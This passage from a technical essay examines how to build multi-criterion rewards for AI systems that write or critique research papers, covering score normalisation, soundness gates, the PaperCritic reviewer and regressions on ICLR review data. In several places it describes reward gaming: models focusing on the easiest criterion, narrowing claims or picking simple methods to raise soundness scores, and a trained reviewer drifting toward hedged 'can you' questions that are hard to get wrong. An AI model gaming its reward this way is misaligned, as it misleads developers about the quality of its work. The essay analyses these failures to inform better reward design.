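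$$0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2.$$

A paper that beats its rival on all three criteria gets 1.0, five times as much. Adding the scores first and normalising afterwards would give both winners +1. A final step rescales the signals across the whole training batch, which preserves their relative sizes. Liu and colleagues found that normalising each score before adding trained models better than adding first in tool use, mathematics and coding tasks.

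The method can turn tiny differences in predicted review scores into large signals. If four drafts have predicted presentation scores of 3.00, 3.00, 3.00 and 3.02, the last gets a signal of +1.73 on presentation, although the gap is probably noise.

Even after normalising, some criteria are easier to improve than others, and presentation is probably the easiest of ICLR's criteria for a language model to raise. Liu and colleagues observed that when one objective is much easier than the others, models often concentrate on it whatever its weight. They got better results by giving the easier reward only when the harder one passed a threshold than by raising the harder one's weight.

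Correlation between the scores is another complication. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that a weighted sum counts whatever the scores share once for each score. For scores on a common scale, the covariance between the sum and criterion $k$ is

$$w_k + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j \rho_{jk},$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between criteria $j$ and $k$. Take the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 again and suppose that every pair of criteria correlates at 0.5. The covariances are then 0.75 for soundness, 0.65 for contribution and 0.60 for presentation. The developer meant soundness to matter two and a half times as much as presentation, but the reward follows it only 1.25 times as closely.

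Whether this is a fault depends on what the weights are for. If a weight is the price of one more point on a criterion, correlation calls for no correction. If it is supposed to cap the influence of presentation, the cap doesn't hold. Olaleye and colleagues tried converting the scores into uncorrelated components before applying the weights, and the cure can be worse than the problem. With two criteria weighted $a > b$, the lighter one ends up with a negative weight whenever the correlation exceeds

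$$\frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}.$$

For soundness at 0.5 and presentation at 0.2, the threshold is 0.69. Above it, training would favour the less clear of two equally sound papers. Something similar happened in one mathematics experiment, where the reward for correct formatting fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

### Separate rewards for research ideas

Li, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *LDC*, made an early attempt to train on separate research criteria. They trained small language models to propose research ideas, each with a method and an experiment plan, and rewarded novelty, feasibility and effectiveness. An idea counted as feasible if someone could carry it out in one or two months with limited computing power, and as effective if it was likely to improve experimental results. Neither criterion is the same as soundness, since a quick experiment can be feasible and still prove nothing.

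They trained three reward models, for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness, on 3,271 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. The novelty scores for 2023 papers came straight from the reviews. For 2024 papers, the language model Llama 3 produced the novelty scores from the abstract, related work and review comments. Llama 3 also produced every feasibility and effectiveness score, because reviewers had not rated those qualities. So two of the three reward models were trained entirely on scores that Llama 3 assigned based on papers and reviews, which a developer could easily mistake for reviewers' own judgments.

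To balance the criteria, Li, Jing and colleagues added three "controllers" to the generator. Each is a set of learned parameters that shifts the model's internal activity towards one criterion, with an adjustable strength. They trained each controller on its own reward and combined the three only when the model was writing. They did this partly because some compromises never get the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose the possible papers score 4 and 1, 1 and 4, or 2 and 2 on two criteria. No weights give the third paper the highest total, although a developer might prefer it to papers that do poorly on one criterion. Another reason was that opposing rewards cancel out in a sum. That argument is weaker, because the controllers' effects also add up during writing and can cancel there.

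The strengths could stay fixed or change from sentence to sentence, for instance to stress novelty in the method and feasibility in the experiment plan. A small network learned to set them by training on 1,000 generated ideas with overall scores above 8, so what counted as a good balance still depended on an overall score. GPT-4 graded the results from 1 to 10.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Novelty | Feasibility | Overall |
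|---|---|---|---|
| No controllers | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Novelty controller only | 6.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Feasibility controller only | 5.1 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| All three, fixed strength | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| All three, varying strength | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.3 |

A further test showed a trade-off between novelty and feasibility. Raising the strength of the novelty controller from 1 to 4 increased novelty from 6.4 to 7.3 but cut feasibility from 6.1 to 4.9. A developer who saw only the overall score could have missed this because the controller barely changed that score.

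Human experts also rated the version with varying strengths above the one without controllers, 5.8 to 5.4 overall. Novelty and feasibility scores rose, but effectiveness went from 5.5 to 5.4, a stall that separate scores make visible. But the experts spent about three minutes on each idea and agreed only moderately about novelty. The study also has no version trained on reviewers' overall ratings, so it can't show that separate rewards work better than a single one.

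Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the idea of varying the emphasis within a text further in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*. They apply each reward to the words it concerns, so the penalty for a formatting error, for example, falls mainly on the words that caused it. They tested this on tasks such as database queries, where a program checks specific parts of the output. A soundness score for a whole paper doesn't show which passages raised or lowered it.

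### One reward that draws on several criteria

IdeaReward, which Xin and colleagues trained to compare research ideas, gives each idea a single score, but its training data includes information about separate criteria. The data consists of 8,697 pairs labelled from peer reviews, 5,487 labelled from citations and 5,486 synthetic pairs. In 1,272 of the synthetic pairs, a language model had deliberately weakened one idea's novelty, feasibility, significance or clarity. The reward model learns that weakening any of these should lower the score, without anyone having to set a weight for each. The criteria are still weighted in effect, but the weights depend on the mix of training pairs and are hard to determine.

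Tests of other evaluators give some reason to avoid simple averages. Three evaluators used the same language model, GLM-5.2, to pick the accepted paper's idea in each of 1,580 pairs. One averaged ratings of interestingness, feasibility and novelty, and was right 56.5% of the time. Another averaged five criteria and was right 54.5% of the time. The third rated four criteria and then gave a separate overall score, which was right 60.6% of the time. The prompts differed in other ways and one evaluator could search the literature, so the form of the score may not explain the whole gap.

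Xin and colleagues also tested which criteria each evaluator could judge. For each of novelty, feasibility, significance and clarity, they used 50 pairs of papers in which reviewers had scored one paper at least a point higher on that criterion. The feasibility labels were reviewers' scores for soundness or, at NeurIPS, quality, so the term means something different here than in the 2024 study. ICLR's contribution score doesn't separate novelty from significance, so a language model supplied those labels for ICLR papers. IdeaReward did well on feasibility, while all but one of the other evaluators were particularly weak on it.

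This result is encouraging for a single reward, but it doesn't show that IdeaReward distinguishes between the criteria. The pairs matched on venue and research area but not on the other three criteria. Papers with higher soundness scores often score higher on the other criteria too, so a model that detected only general quality could do well on all four tests. Pairs that differ in soundness but match on everything else would be a better test.

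## The case for rewarding soundness first

A developer who rewards each criterion separately still has to decide how much each one counts. One option is to put soundness first, because the value of a paper's other merits depends on it. An important finding is worth little if the evidence doesn't support it, and clear writing makes an unsupported claim easier to believe.

A short calculation shows when this argument works. Let $p$ be the probability that a paper's main claim is true and $v$ its value to other researchers if it is. If the claim is false, people who rely on it waste effort, and they probably waste more on claims that look important. Call that loss $kv$. The paper's expected value is then

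$$pv - (1-p)kv,$$

which is positive only if $p > k/(1+k)$. With $k = 1$, the claim has to be more likely true than false. Because $v$ drops out of the condition, importance can't make up for weak evidence, and a more important claim below the threshold has a larger expected loss. But if a false claim did the same damage however important it looked, a sufficiently important long shot would be worth publishing.

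Soundness also seems easier to judge fairly. A reviewer who objects that an experiment lacks a baseline can point to where it should be, and the authors can show if the reviewer overlooked it, but they can't refute a reviewer who finds the topic dull. For this reason, the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2023 conference (ACL 2023) advised authors to concentrate their replies on soundness. In *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023*, Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues (2023) cite an earlier survey in which 54% of reviewers reported reading papers that were in the right area but on subjects that didn't interest them. They suspect that this explains some middling recommendations for papers in which reviewers found no real fault.

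Developers can also test some claims directly. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes rewards for AI agents that reproduce published findings on a smaller scale. An AI judge can read an agent's code and rerun it to check the agent's claims.

### Sole reward, gate or weight

"Soundness first" could mean rewarding soundness alone, giving it a heavy weight, or using it as a gate, which is a minimum score that a paper must reach before its other scores count. The table applies each option to the earlier papers A and B, to B after a rewrite that raises only its presentation score, and to the balanced paper C. The brackets give the soundness, contribution and presentation scores.

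| Reward | A (4, 2, 3) | B (2, 4, 3) | B rewritten (2, 4, 4) | C (3, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness only | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Contribution, if soundness is at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Every option ranks A above B, but the gate ranks C above both. Rewriting B raises its reward only under the weighted sum, assuming that better wording doesn't change the soundness score, which it may.

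Weighting soundness heavily doesn't give it strict priority. With the weights in the table, B still wins, with 2.7 against 2.4 for a paper that scores 3, 1 and 3. For whole-number scores from 1 to 4, the sounder paper is certain to win only if soundness has a weight above 0.75, because one point of soundness then outweighs a three-point deficit on everything else.

A gate gives soundness strict priority, but it provides less information for training. If every draft in a group fails, they all get zero and the generator gets no signal about how to improve. A developer can fix this by giving failing drafts a reward that rises with soundness but stays below that of any passing draft. Drafts that pass still gain nothing from further soundness, so A's extra rigour goes unrewarded under this gate. A small prediction error near the threshold can also remove a paper's entire reward, for example if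 its soundness is predicted as 2.9 instead of 3.1.

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaScientist*, use a gate to train agents that find gaps in the literature, develop ideas and write research proposals. The main part of the reward is

$$g \cdot \frac{r_1 + r_2 + r_3}{3},$$

where $r_1$ is an AI judge's rating of the work, $r_2$ its agreement with a human paper on the same problem, and $r_3$ the overlap in citations. The gate $g$ is 1 if the work passes checks on structure, compliance with the task, citations and use of tools, and 0 otherwise. Two of the three agents must also satisfy an AI judge on method. These checks are not a soundness score, since a proposal has no results to support yet, but a developer could put a soundness threshold in the same place.

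### PaperCritic

Any of these rewards needs a way to measure soundness. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained an AI reviewer to assess only soundness, leaving aside novelty, interest and clarity. Most earlier AI reviewers learned to imitate whole human reviews, which mix all four.

PaperCritic writes a list of criticisms, called review points. A review point is *sound* if its premises are correct, according to the paper or to knowledge in the field. "Sound" here describes the criticism, not the paper. For example, a complaint that the authors ran their experiment only once is unsound if the paper reports five runs. A review point is *substantive* if it gives readers at least moderate reason to doubt one of the paper's main claims or the key evidence behind it. A complaint about a mislabelled axis may be sound without being substantive.

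These definitions came from seven AI researchers, who rated review points and explained their ratings. All seven used both criteria, but Ryu and colleagues had already set aside explanations about novelty, interest or clarity, which makes this agreement less impressive.

The dataset contains 23,215 review points on 989 ICLR submissions from 2020 to 2023. Human reviewers wrote 62% of the points and GPT-5.2 wrote the rest. GPT-5.4 labelled every point, judging 27% sound and substantive, 28% sound but not substantive, and 45% not sound, including some that it couldn't settle. GPT-5.2 wrote 73% of the sound and substantive points, while humans wrote 81% of the unsound ones. GPT-5.2's criticism may be more careful, but GPT-5.4 may also be biased towards criticism from a closely related model.

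The reward has two parts. Precision, $P$, is the share of a review's points that are sound and substantive. Recall, $R$, is the share of the paper's known sound and substantive points that the review covers. The dataset has about six of these per paper. The reward is the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

which is high only if both parts are. A review that makes one good point and misses the other five has perfect precision, but its F1 is only 0.29. A review with eight points, four of them good, that covers three of the six known concerns gets 0.5.

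Ryu and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model (4 billion parameters) to reproduce the good review points. They then had it write six reviews of each paper and used reinforcement learning to favour those with higher F1. Smaller models replaced GPT-5.4 as judges during training. The premise-checking judge's labels had a correlation of only 0.41 with GPT-5.4's, but that was enough to be useful. With a judge whose labels had essentially no correlation with GPT-5.4's, the final F1 was 19.7 out of 100 instead of 45.1.

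For comparison, Ryu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model by conventional methods, such as rewarding it for reviews that resembled a reference review or that an AI judge preferred to human criticism. The best of these models scored 23.7. The gap is large, but only PaperCritic had trained on the measure used in the test. The test is also weak evidence about imitating ordinary human reviews, because some of the conventionally trained models learned from the same filtered points as PaperCritic.

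Larger models came closer, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 39.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 39.3, and PaperCritic's lead over DeepSeek could be due to chance. Opus 5 covered more of the known concerns than PaperCritic (74% against 51%), but a smaller share of its points were sound and substantive (29% against 47%). PaperCritic still scored higher than both models when Gemini 3.8 Flash did the grading. On papers from *Nature* and related journals, training raised the Qwen model's F1 from 22.7 to 58.7, so the benefit of training was not specific to machine learning.

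When recall was removed from the reward, precision rose to 65%, but the reviews covered only 10% of the known concerns. Without the check on premises, coverage was 53%, but only 13% of the points were sound and substantive. Even the full reward encouraged some caution. The share of review points containing the phrase "can you" rose from zero to 72%. A request such as "can you show that this holds for larger models?" asserts very little, so it is hard to get wrong. GPT-5.4 judged these points sound more often than others.

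#### How objective the labels are

Three PhD students independently labelled 226 review points on seven papers. Their judgments of whether a point was both sound and substantive had an average correlation of 0.60. If each student accepts 27% of the points, as GPT-5.4 did across the dataset, then when one student accepts a point, another also accepts it about 71% of the time. GPT-5.4's judgments had a correlation of 0.62 with the students', about the same as the students' with each other.

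That 0.60 is much higher than the correlation of 0.19 that Arbuzov and colleagues estimated for two first-round overall ratings of one paper. The comparison overstates the advantage of soundness, though, because judging a single criticism against a written definition is easier than rating a whole paper. And 0.60 is far below the agreement one would expect from running a program's tests. The students agreed less about how serious a problem was (0.56) than about whether the criticism's premises were correct (0.64). A soundness score depends on both, so it still involves judgment.

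The boundary between soundness and contribution is also blurred. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which prepared the dataset, were told to count some complaints about novelty as complaints about soundness, such as a reviewer's argument that the paper hadn't shown how its main contribution differed from earlier work.

#### From criticism to a reward for papers

PaperCritic is rewarded for good criticism, and Ryu and colleagues did not use it to train a system that writes papers. Counting its criticisms would not be enough for that purpose. Nearly all of its reviews contain at least eight points, so the count would barely separate strong papers from weak ones, and more than half of the points are unsound or insubstantial. A developer would need another model to check each point and judge how seriously the valid ones weaken the paper.

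### Venues that separate soundness from importance

Under its *Acceptance Criteria*, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) judges papers on whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings and could understand them from the paper. Reviewers answer yes or no on the evidence and on the interest, and explain each answer.

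TMLR calls the evidence question the most important one. It treats interest as more subjective and tells reviewers who are unsure about it to assume that the paper meets the standard. The journal doesn't reject papers for lacking novelty or significance, but it gives certifications such as "Featured" to those that seem especially significant. As a reward, this would be two pass/fail criteria, evidence and interest, followed by a bonus for significance. TMLR expects papers written entirely by current AI systems to have trouble meeting the interest criterion.

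Authors can close a gap between claims and evidence by adding evidence or by claiming less. Paper B, for example, tests a general explanation of forgetting on one small model. If Paper B claimed only that the explanation fits that model, it could pass the evidence test without a new experiment. The paper would be more honest, but narrowing claims would also be an easy way for a generator to raise its soundness score, and the general question would still be open.

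ACL 2023 replaced the usual single recommendation with scores for soundness and excitement. On the *ACL'23 Peer Review Form*, reviewers score soundness by judging whether any venue associated with the conference should accept the paper, leaving aside novelty and excitement. This makes the score closer to an overall recommendation that ignores taste than to ICLR's soundness score. The organisers argued that soundness mattered more because no venue should publish unsound work. They took low soundness and high excitement to indicate a great idea that needs more development, a description that would fit B.

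The organisers also conceded that soundness scores might favour technically simpler papers, since reviewers find complex methods harder to check. Rewarding a generator for high soundness scores could therefore lead it to choose simple methods even where a complex one would be better.

ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for the Association for Computational Linguistics' conferences, uses something closer to a soundness threshold with a further reward for other qualities. Soundness and reproducibility are the main criteria for Findings, which publishes papers outside the main conference programme. Reviewers may also consider novelty and impact when recommending a paper for the main conference.

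#### The Discovery Stack pilot

*Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes* (McGargill, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested separate scores in biology. Its Quality score measures rigour, reproducibility and whether the data support the conclusions, so it is close to soundness. Its Impact score measures how far the findings advance understanding.

The pilot covered 18 manuscripts in immunology and cancer biology. Reviewers first judged Quality using 13 rating items, including controls and statistics. The authors could respond to these reviews. The same reviewers then scored Impact on a separate form with five rating items. Additional reviewers, who could read the Quality reviews and the authors' responses, scored only Impact. The pilot produced 50 Quality reviews and 114 Impact reviews.

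McGargill and colleagues found that Quality scores for the same manuscript varied less than Impact scores on all three of their measures of spread. They compared scores for 16 manuscripts, after excluding one outlier and one manuscript without extra Impact reviewers. The difference remained when they randomly dropped Impact reviews to equalise the numbers, so it doesn't come from Impact having more reviewers.

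However, it may come partly from the forms, because a score that averages 13 items smooths out more random error than one that averages five. The two scores also overlapped, with a correlation of 0.73 across manuscripts among reviewers who gave both. McGargill and colleagues expected some overlap, because a badly executed study is unlikely to have much impact. They also report that reviewers at soundness-only journals often let importance influence their recommendations. According to a PREreview assessment of the pilot's preprint, *PLOS One* pioneered soundness-only review, while *eLife* rates the strength of evidence and the significance of the findings on separate scales.

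### Why agreement is not accuracy

Close scores don't show that reviewers can tell good work from bad. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) describes evaluators who lazily give everything the median score, so they agree almost perfectly but their scores are useless. The pilot's measures of spread can't rule out a milder version of this. If most manuscripts received similar Quality scores, reviewers would look consistent even if they could hardly tell the manuscripts apart. A better measure would compare the spread of scores within each manuscript to the differences in scores between manuscripts.

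Reviewers can also agree because they all make the same mistake, as they may when a paper is polished. For example, if an AI system accidentally includes test data in the training data and the error is visible only in the code, every reviewer who reads just the paper might give it a 4 for soundness.

A paper's text may reveal little about its soundness. In an example from Bichler and Gopal, set in a journal founded by AI agents, referees who read only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of the 16 corrected versions. A reward based on those judgments would barely reward a generator for fixing its mistakes. The sample is small, but it suggests that the case for rewarding soundness is much stronger if the judge can inspect the code and data.

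### Safe and trivial papers

The main objection to rewarding only soundness is that the easiest claims to support are often the least interesting. A generator could earn a 4 for soundness every time by confirming that a known method works on one more dataset. TMLR gives the example of a class report that reruns a published paper's experiments without finding anything of wider use. TMLR might reject such a report for lack of interest even if its claims were well supported.

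AI agents' studies have already scored high on rigour and low on novelty, so rewarding only soundness would target the quality these systems least need to improve. Similarly, in Bichler and Gopal's economic model of screening, valid but marginal papers pass a validity check, so the more common they are relative to flawed papers, the more a journal gains from judging significance. If a generator produced 60 marginal papers and 20 flawed ones, a small improvement in screening for significance would be worth about three times as much as the same improvement in screening for validity, before some adjustments in the model.

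Supporters of soundness can reply that papers that pass the gate can then be rewarded for contribution, so a generator gains nothing from making a safe paper even safer. This answers the objection well, but it brings back a reward that depends on taste. It also makes the result depend heavily on where the developer sets the gate. A minimum soundness score of 2 makes B the winner, a minimum of 3 makes C the winner, and a minimum of 4 leaves only A.

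McGargill and colleagues suggest that much larger datasets could eventually support a standard threshold for rigour, if researchers can show that the scores are well calibrated, reproducible and predictive, though they did not design their pilot to find one.

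## How reviewers turn criterion scores into an overall score

In every review, reviewers judge how criterion scores should count toward the overall score, without stating that judgment. A developer who chooses weights or sets a gate makes the same judgment explicitly. A reward model trained on overall recommendations will learn the judgment reviewers usually make. A developer who prefers different weights also needs to estimate reviewers' usual judgment, to see how far their own differs from it. ICLR's public reviews can be used to estimate it.

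### Shared priorities and individual disagreement

Sociologists call the conversion of unlike qualities into one measure commensuration. Lee (2015), in *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*, argues that bias can enter when reviewers combine criterion scores, even if every score is fair. Institutions often give reviewers little guidance on how to combine them. NIH, for example, tells grant reviewers to weigh the criteria as they see fit.

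Reviewers can differ in how they weigh the criteria. A single reviewer may also apply different weights to different authors, for example by rejecting an unknown author's paper for a limited experiment but excusing the same flaw in a famous author's paper. Finally, reviewers may all share a priority that works against the goals of science, and Lee concentrates on this last problem.

Averaging over many reviewers doesn't remove a skew they share in how they weight criteria, just as it doesn't remove a shared taste for polish. Researchers can use review data to estimate the average weight reviewers give a criterion, but not the weight that would best serve science, because that depends on what one thinks science should achieve.

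Lee's main example of a skew is journals' preference for new and statistically significant results. In an analysis of 4,600 papers that Lee cites, the share reporting such results ranged from 70% in space science to 92% in psychology and psychiatry. In a survey of social science editors, 72% considered new effects more important to publish than successful replications. Each rejection of a null result may be defensible, but together the rejections distort the published record, so analyses that pool published studies exaggerate effects. In response, many authors never submit null results, and some use questionable methods that make a significant result more likely. A generator trained on these reviewers' scores would have the same incentives as these authors.

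Lee sees a skew against novelty in grant review. An analysis of 32,546 NIH applications from 2010 found that a one-point change in the approach score, which covers methods, was associated with a 6.7-point change in the overall score, compared with only 1.4 points for innovation. The two criteria also conflict. In a survey of 288 reviewers for an NIH award for pioneering work, respondents associated the most innovative projects with methodological risk. Papers A and B present the same trade-off.

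Lee lists remedies without ranking them. An institution can tell reviewers how to weigh the criteria, or drop some criteria. It can also let reviewers weigh the criteria as they like and correct for their priorities afterwards, for instance by reserving some places for work that scores very high on a quality reviewers tend to underweight. A developer who selects ten papers from a hundred could similarly choose eight by overall score and two by soundness score.

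### Estimating the shared rule

Most attempts to estimate how people combine criteria begin by assuming a weighted sum. Kitch and Shah assume only that a higher criterion score never lowers the overall score. If $x$ and $x'$ are two sets of criterion scores, and $x$ is at least as high as $x'$ on every criterion, then

$$f(x) \ge f(x').$$

Here $f$ is the community preference function, the rule that best maps many reviewers' criterion scores to their overall ratings. It can include thresholds, and the effect of one criterion's score on the overall rating can depend on the other scores.

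ICLR has three criteria with four possible scores each, which allows 64 combinations, so $f$ is a table of 64 numbers. For a common combination, the estimate is close to the average rating that reviewers gave with those scores. Sometimes a combination with higher scores has a lower average rating. If reviews with scores of 3, 3 and 2 averaged 5.1 and reviews with 3, 3 and 3 averaged 5.0, the method would give both combinations the same value, between 5.0 and 5.1.

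With few reviews, such a flexible table would pick up noise. Kitch and Shah therefore choose $f$ to minimise

$$\text{average squared error} + \lambda \times \text{average squared distance from the closest weighted sum}.$$

Setting $\lambda$ to zero leaves the table unconstrained, and an infinite $\lambda$ forces a weighted sum. They fit the function on three-quarters of the data and keep the $\lambda$ whose fit best predicts the remaining quarter.

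For 75,859 reviews of 19,494 ICLR 2026 submissions, the best $\lambda$ was zero, and a pure weighted sum made the worst predictions of all the settings tried. This is strong evidence that reviewers don't use a weighted sum, but little evidence about how far they depart from one, because with so many reviews and only 64 combinations, even a slight departure would show up. On hotel ratings, Kitch and Shah's method reduced prediction error by only 8% to 12% compared with a weighted sum, and they suggest that linear regression may be good enough for just predicting noisy scores.

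In the estimated table, one more point on a criterion adds about 0.4 to the rating when the other two criteria are at 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they are at 3 or 4. A weighted sum would add the same amount in both cases. Multiplying the three scores would make the gain more than five times as large in the second case, if all score combinations were equally common, so reviewers fall between adding and multiplying.

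This is mildly reassuring, because polish will rarely rescue a weak paper. Raising its presentation score by a point raises its overall rating by only about a fifth of a level. But group-relative training can remove this protection. If every draft in a group is weak, dividing by the group's small standard deviation gives a 0.4-point gain the same training signal as a 1.2-point gain among strong drafts. The review form may also partly explain the pattern, since a reviewer who has already decided to reject a paper has little reason to choose carefully between a 2 and a 0.

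### Which criterion predicts the rating best

To compare the criteria, Kitch and Shah fit a separate function to every subset of them and measure how much the predictions improve when a criterion joins. The improvement depends on which criteria are already there, so they average over all the orders in which the three could join. This average is the criterion's Shapley value. For contribution it is

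$$\tfrac13[v(c)-v(\varnothing)]+\tfrac16[v(c,s)-v(s)]+\tfrac16[v(c,p)-v(p)]+\tfrac13[v(c,s,p)-v(s,p)],$$

where $c$, $s$ and $p$ stand for contribution, soundness and presentation, and $v$ is minus the squared error on held-out reviews. With no criteria at all, the prediction is simply the average rating.

Contribution accounts for 47% of the three criteria's combined power to predict the overall score. Soundness comes second and presentation last, though neither is close to zero. Kitch and Shah found similar results for 2025.

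The 47% is a share of what the criteria can predict, which is only part of the variation in ratings. For human reviews from ICLR 2024, even the best-fitting function left a mean squared error of 1.25. By Arbuzov and colleagues' figures, the total variance of final ratings that year was about 2.8, so the criterion scores seem to account for a little over half of it. If contribution's share was about the same in 2024, contribution scores accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in ratings.

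Bichler and Gopal, whose theory of journals turns on how strongly reviewers reward presentation, used a more conventional method on 150,634 reviews from 2024 to 2026. For reviewer $j$ of paper $i$, they fit

$$\text{rating}_{ij} = \alpha_i + \beta_S S_{ij} + \beta_P P_{ij} + \beta_C C_{ij} + \beta_H H_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $S$, $P$ and $C$ are the criterion scores, $H$ is the reviewer's confidence and $\varepsilon$ is an error. Each paper has its own constant $\alpha_i$, so the coefficients come entirely from differences between reviewers of the same paper. If a fashionable topic raises all of a paper's ratings equally, the constant absorbs the effect. The table gives the change in rating, in standard deviations, that goes with one more point on each criterion.

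| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 0.322 | 0.319 | 0.390 |
| Presentation | 0.195 | 0.204 | 0.244 |
| Contribution | 0.524 | 0.493 | 0.605 |
| Presentation as a share of contribution | 37% | 41% | 40% |

Rescaled to sum to one, the 2026 coefficients are 0.31 for soundness, 0.20 for presentation and 0.49 for contribution. These are almost exactly the weights of the invented reviewer who stressed contribution and preferred Paper B. With these coefficients, B would score $2(0.605-0.390)$, or 0.43, standard deviations higher than A.

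The criteria rank in the same order for acceptance decisions. Bichler and Gopal also modelled the odds of acceptance from each paper's average criterion scores, allowing for differences between research areas. In 2026, one more point in the average contribution score multiplied the odds by about 14, compared with 4 for soundness and 3 for presentation.

The 2024 and 2025 ratings date from after the discussion with authors. Kargaran and colleagues found that 71% of reviewers who changed their rating in 2025 changed none of their other scores, so many criterion scores from those years reflect an earlier opinion than the rating beside them. ICLR's reset of the 2026 scores removed this mismatch, which may partly explain why all three coefficients are higher that year. Developers who train on the older data should probably use the ratings from before the discussion.

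Simple correlations show a similar pattern. In the 2024 and 2025 data, Kargaran and colleagues found that the overall rating correlates most strongly with contribution, followed by soundness. Papers chosen for talks scored higher than rejected papers by 0.86 points on contribution, 0.70 on soundness and 0.64 on presentation.

They also had GPT-4o sort the strengths and weaknesses in reviews of a sample of 4,000 papers. Complaints about novelty and contribution predicted the rating best, followed by complaints about experiments. Among the strengths, praise for the writing ranked first. The ranking doesn't show whether a remark goes with higher or lower ratings, so this may not mean that reviewers reward polish. They may praise the writing when they can find little else to praise.

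#### An older and stranger result

The results were very different in a much smaller dataset from an earlier conference. Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018), in *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*, released the first public collection of peer reviews for research. It included 275 reviews of 137 submissions to ACL 2017, with scores for seven criteria. The overall recommendation had a correlation of 0.59 with "substance" (the amount of work in the paper), 0.42 with clarity, 0.16 with impact, 0.08 with originality and 0.01 with soundness.

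Taken at face value, the correlations suggest that these reviewers cared about effort and good writing and hardly at all about whether the paper was right. Chance alone can't explain the gap between clarity and soundness, because the sampling error of a correlation is about 0.06 with 275 reviews. A lack of variation can't explain it either, since soundness scores varied about as much as clarity scores. But a paper entered the data only if its author and at least one reviewer volunteered, and the conference accepted 64% of the papers in the data. Such a selective sample is poor evidence about the whole field. The result is more useful as a reason not to assume that weights estimated from one venue's review form will hold at another.

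### Predictive power, coefficients and causal weights

These numbers measure different things, so they can't all be read as how much reviewers care about a criterion. The difference matters once a developer starts changing papers to raise their scores.

How well a criterion score predicts the overall score depends on how much it varies across papers. Suppose reviewers reject every paper with a soundness score of 1, but only one paper in 500 gets a 1. Soundness would determine the outcome for that paper but add almost nothing to the predictions overall.

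A coefficient measures how much the overall score differs between reviews that are one point apart on one criterion and match on the rest. It depends less on how common each score is, provided the assumed form is right. Kitch and Shah prove that when the form is wrong, a weighted sum can rank the criteria in the wrong order or show a difference where none exists.

For example, suppose reviewers accept a paper only if both its soundness and its contribution are high. This rule treats the two criteria identically. Suppose also that, of 1,000 reviews, 500 score both low, 300 score only soundness high, 100 score only contribution high and 100 score both high. A linear regression of acceptance on the two scores gives soundness a coefficient of 0.21 and contribution 0.47. Contribution looks more than twice as important because reviewers reject most papers with high soundness for their low contribution.

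ICLR's data may have a milder version of this problem. Average soundness was higher than average contribution in every decision category that Kargaran and colleagues report, and a point on one criterion is worth more when the others are high. This imbalance could explain some of contribution's lead in Bichler and Gopal's regressions. Kitch and Shah's flexible function avoids the problem of functional form, but their Shapley values still depend on how much each score varies.

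The causal weight of a quality is how much the rating would change if only that quality of the paper changed. A developer most needs to know this weight, but neither method measures it. Bichler and Gopal point out that the same reviewer writes all the scores, so a general impression of the paper can drive both the criterion scores and the rating.

The coefficients could look like a reviewer's priorities even if the reviewer never weighed the criteria. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a reviewer forms an overall impression $g$, records it as the rating, and then sets each criterion score to $g$ plus a random error. If $g$ has variance 1 and the errors have variance 0.5 for contribution, 1 for soundness and 2 for presentation, regressing the rating on the three scores gives coefficients of 0.44, 0.22 and 0.11. Contribution has the largest coefficient only because its score has the smallest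 error variance. Comparing reviewers of the same paper doesn't solve this problem, because each reviewer forms their own impression.

Grant review offers a rough comparison between coefficients and an experiment. Erosheva, Grant and colleagues (2020), in *NIH peer review*, modelled the overall scores in 7,471 reviews of NIH applications. One point on approach went with 0.60 points on the overall score, compared with 0.26 for significance, 0.13 for innovation and only 0.06 for the investigator. Approach counted nearly five times as much as innovation, as in the 2010 figures that Lee cites. (Those figures are about ten times larger, probably because NIH multiplies average overall scores by ten.)

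In the simulated NIH review described earlier, the experimenters changed the proposal itself. Multiplying these coefficients by the changes in the approach, investigator and significance scores predicts that the risky approach would worsen the overall score by about 1.4 points and the risky investigator would worsen it by about 0.3. The actual changes were 1.5 and 0.8. This comparison assumes that both studies used the same nine-point scale, and it leaves out innovation and environment, whose scores may also have changed. Still, someone who relied on the investigator coefficient of 0.06 would have wrongly concluded that reviewers barely care who does the research.

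### How far individual reviewers depart from the shared rule

Kitch and Shah also use the community preference function to examine single reviews. For a review with criterion scores $x_i$ and rating $y_i$, they define commensuration bias as

$$|\hat f(x_i) - y_i|,$$

the gap between the actual rating and the one that the estimated function $\hat f$ implies for those scores. The median gap in the ICLR 2026 reviews is about 0.8 points, where one rating level is 2 points. It exceeds 3 points in 1% of reviews and 4 points in 0.1%.

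Part of this gap is unrelated to reviewers' priorities. The form has no 5, so if the function implies a rating of 5, every reviewer with those scores has a gap of at least one point. The criterion scores are coarse too. One reviewer may give a 3 that is almost a 4, and another a 3 that is barely above a 2, so two reviewers with identical weights can give the same criterion scores and different ratings. A reviewer who is harsh only in the overall rating also produces a gap.

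This notion of bias is also narrower than Lee's because it covers only disagreement with the community, not a skew that the community shares. If ICLR reviewers should give soundness a weight of 0.5 but actually give it about 0.3, a reviewer who uses 0.5 will be counted as biased and the rest will not.

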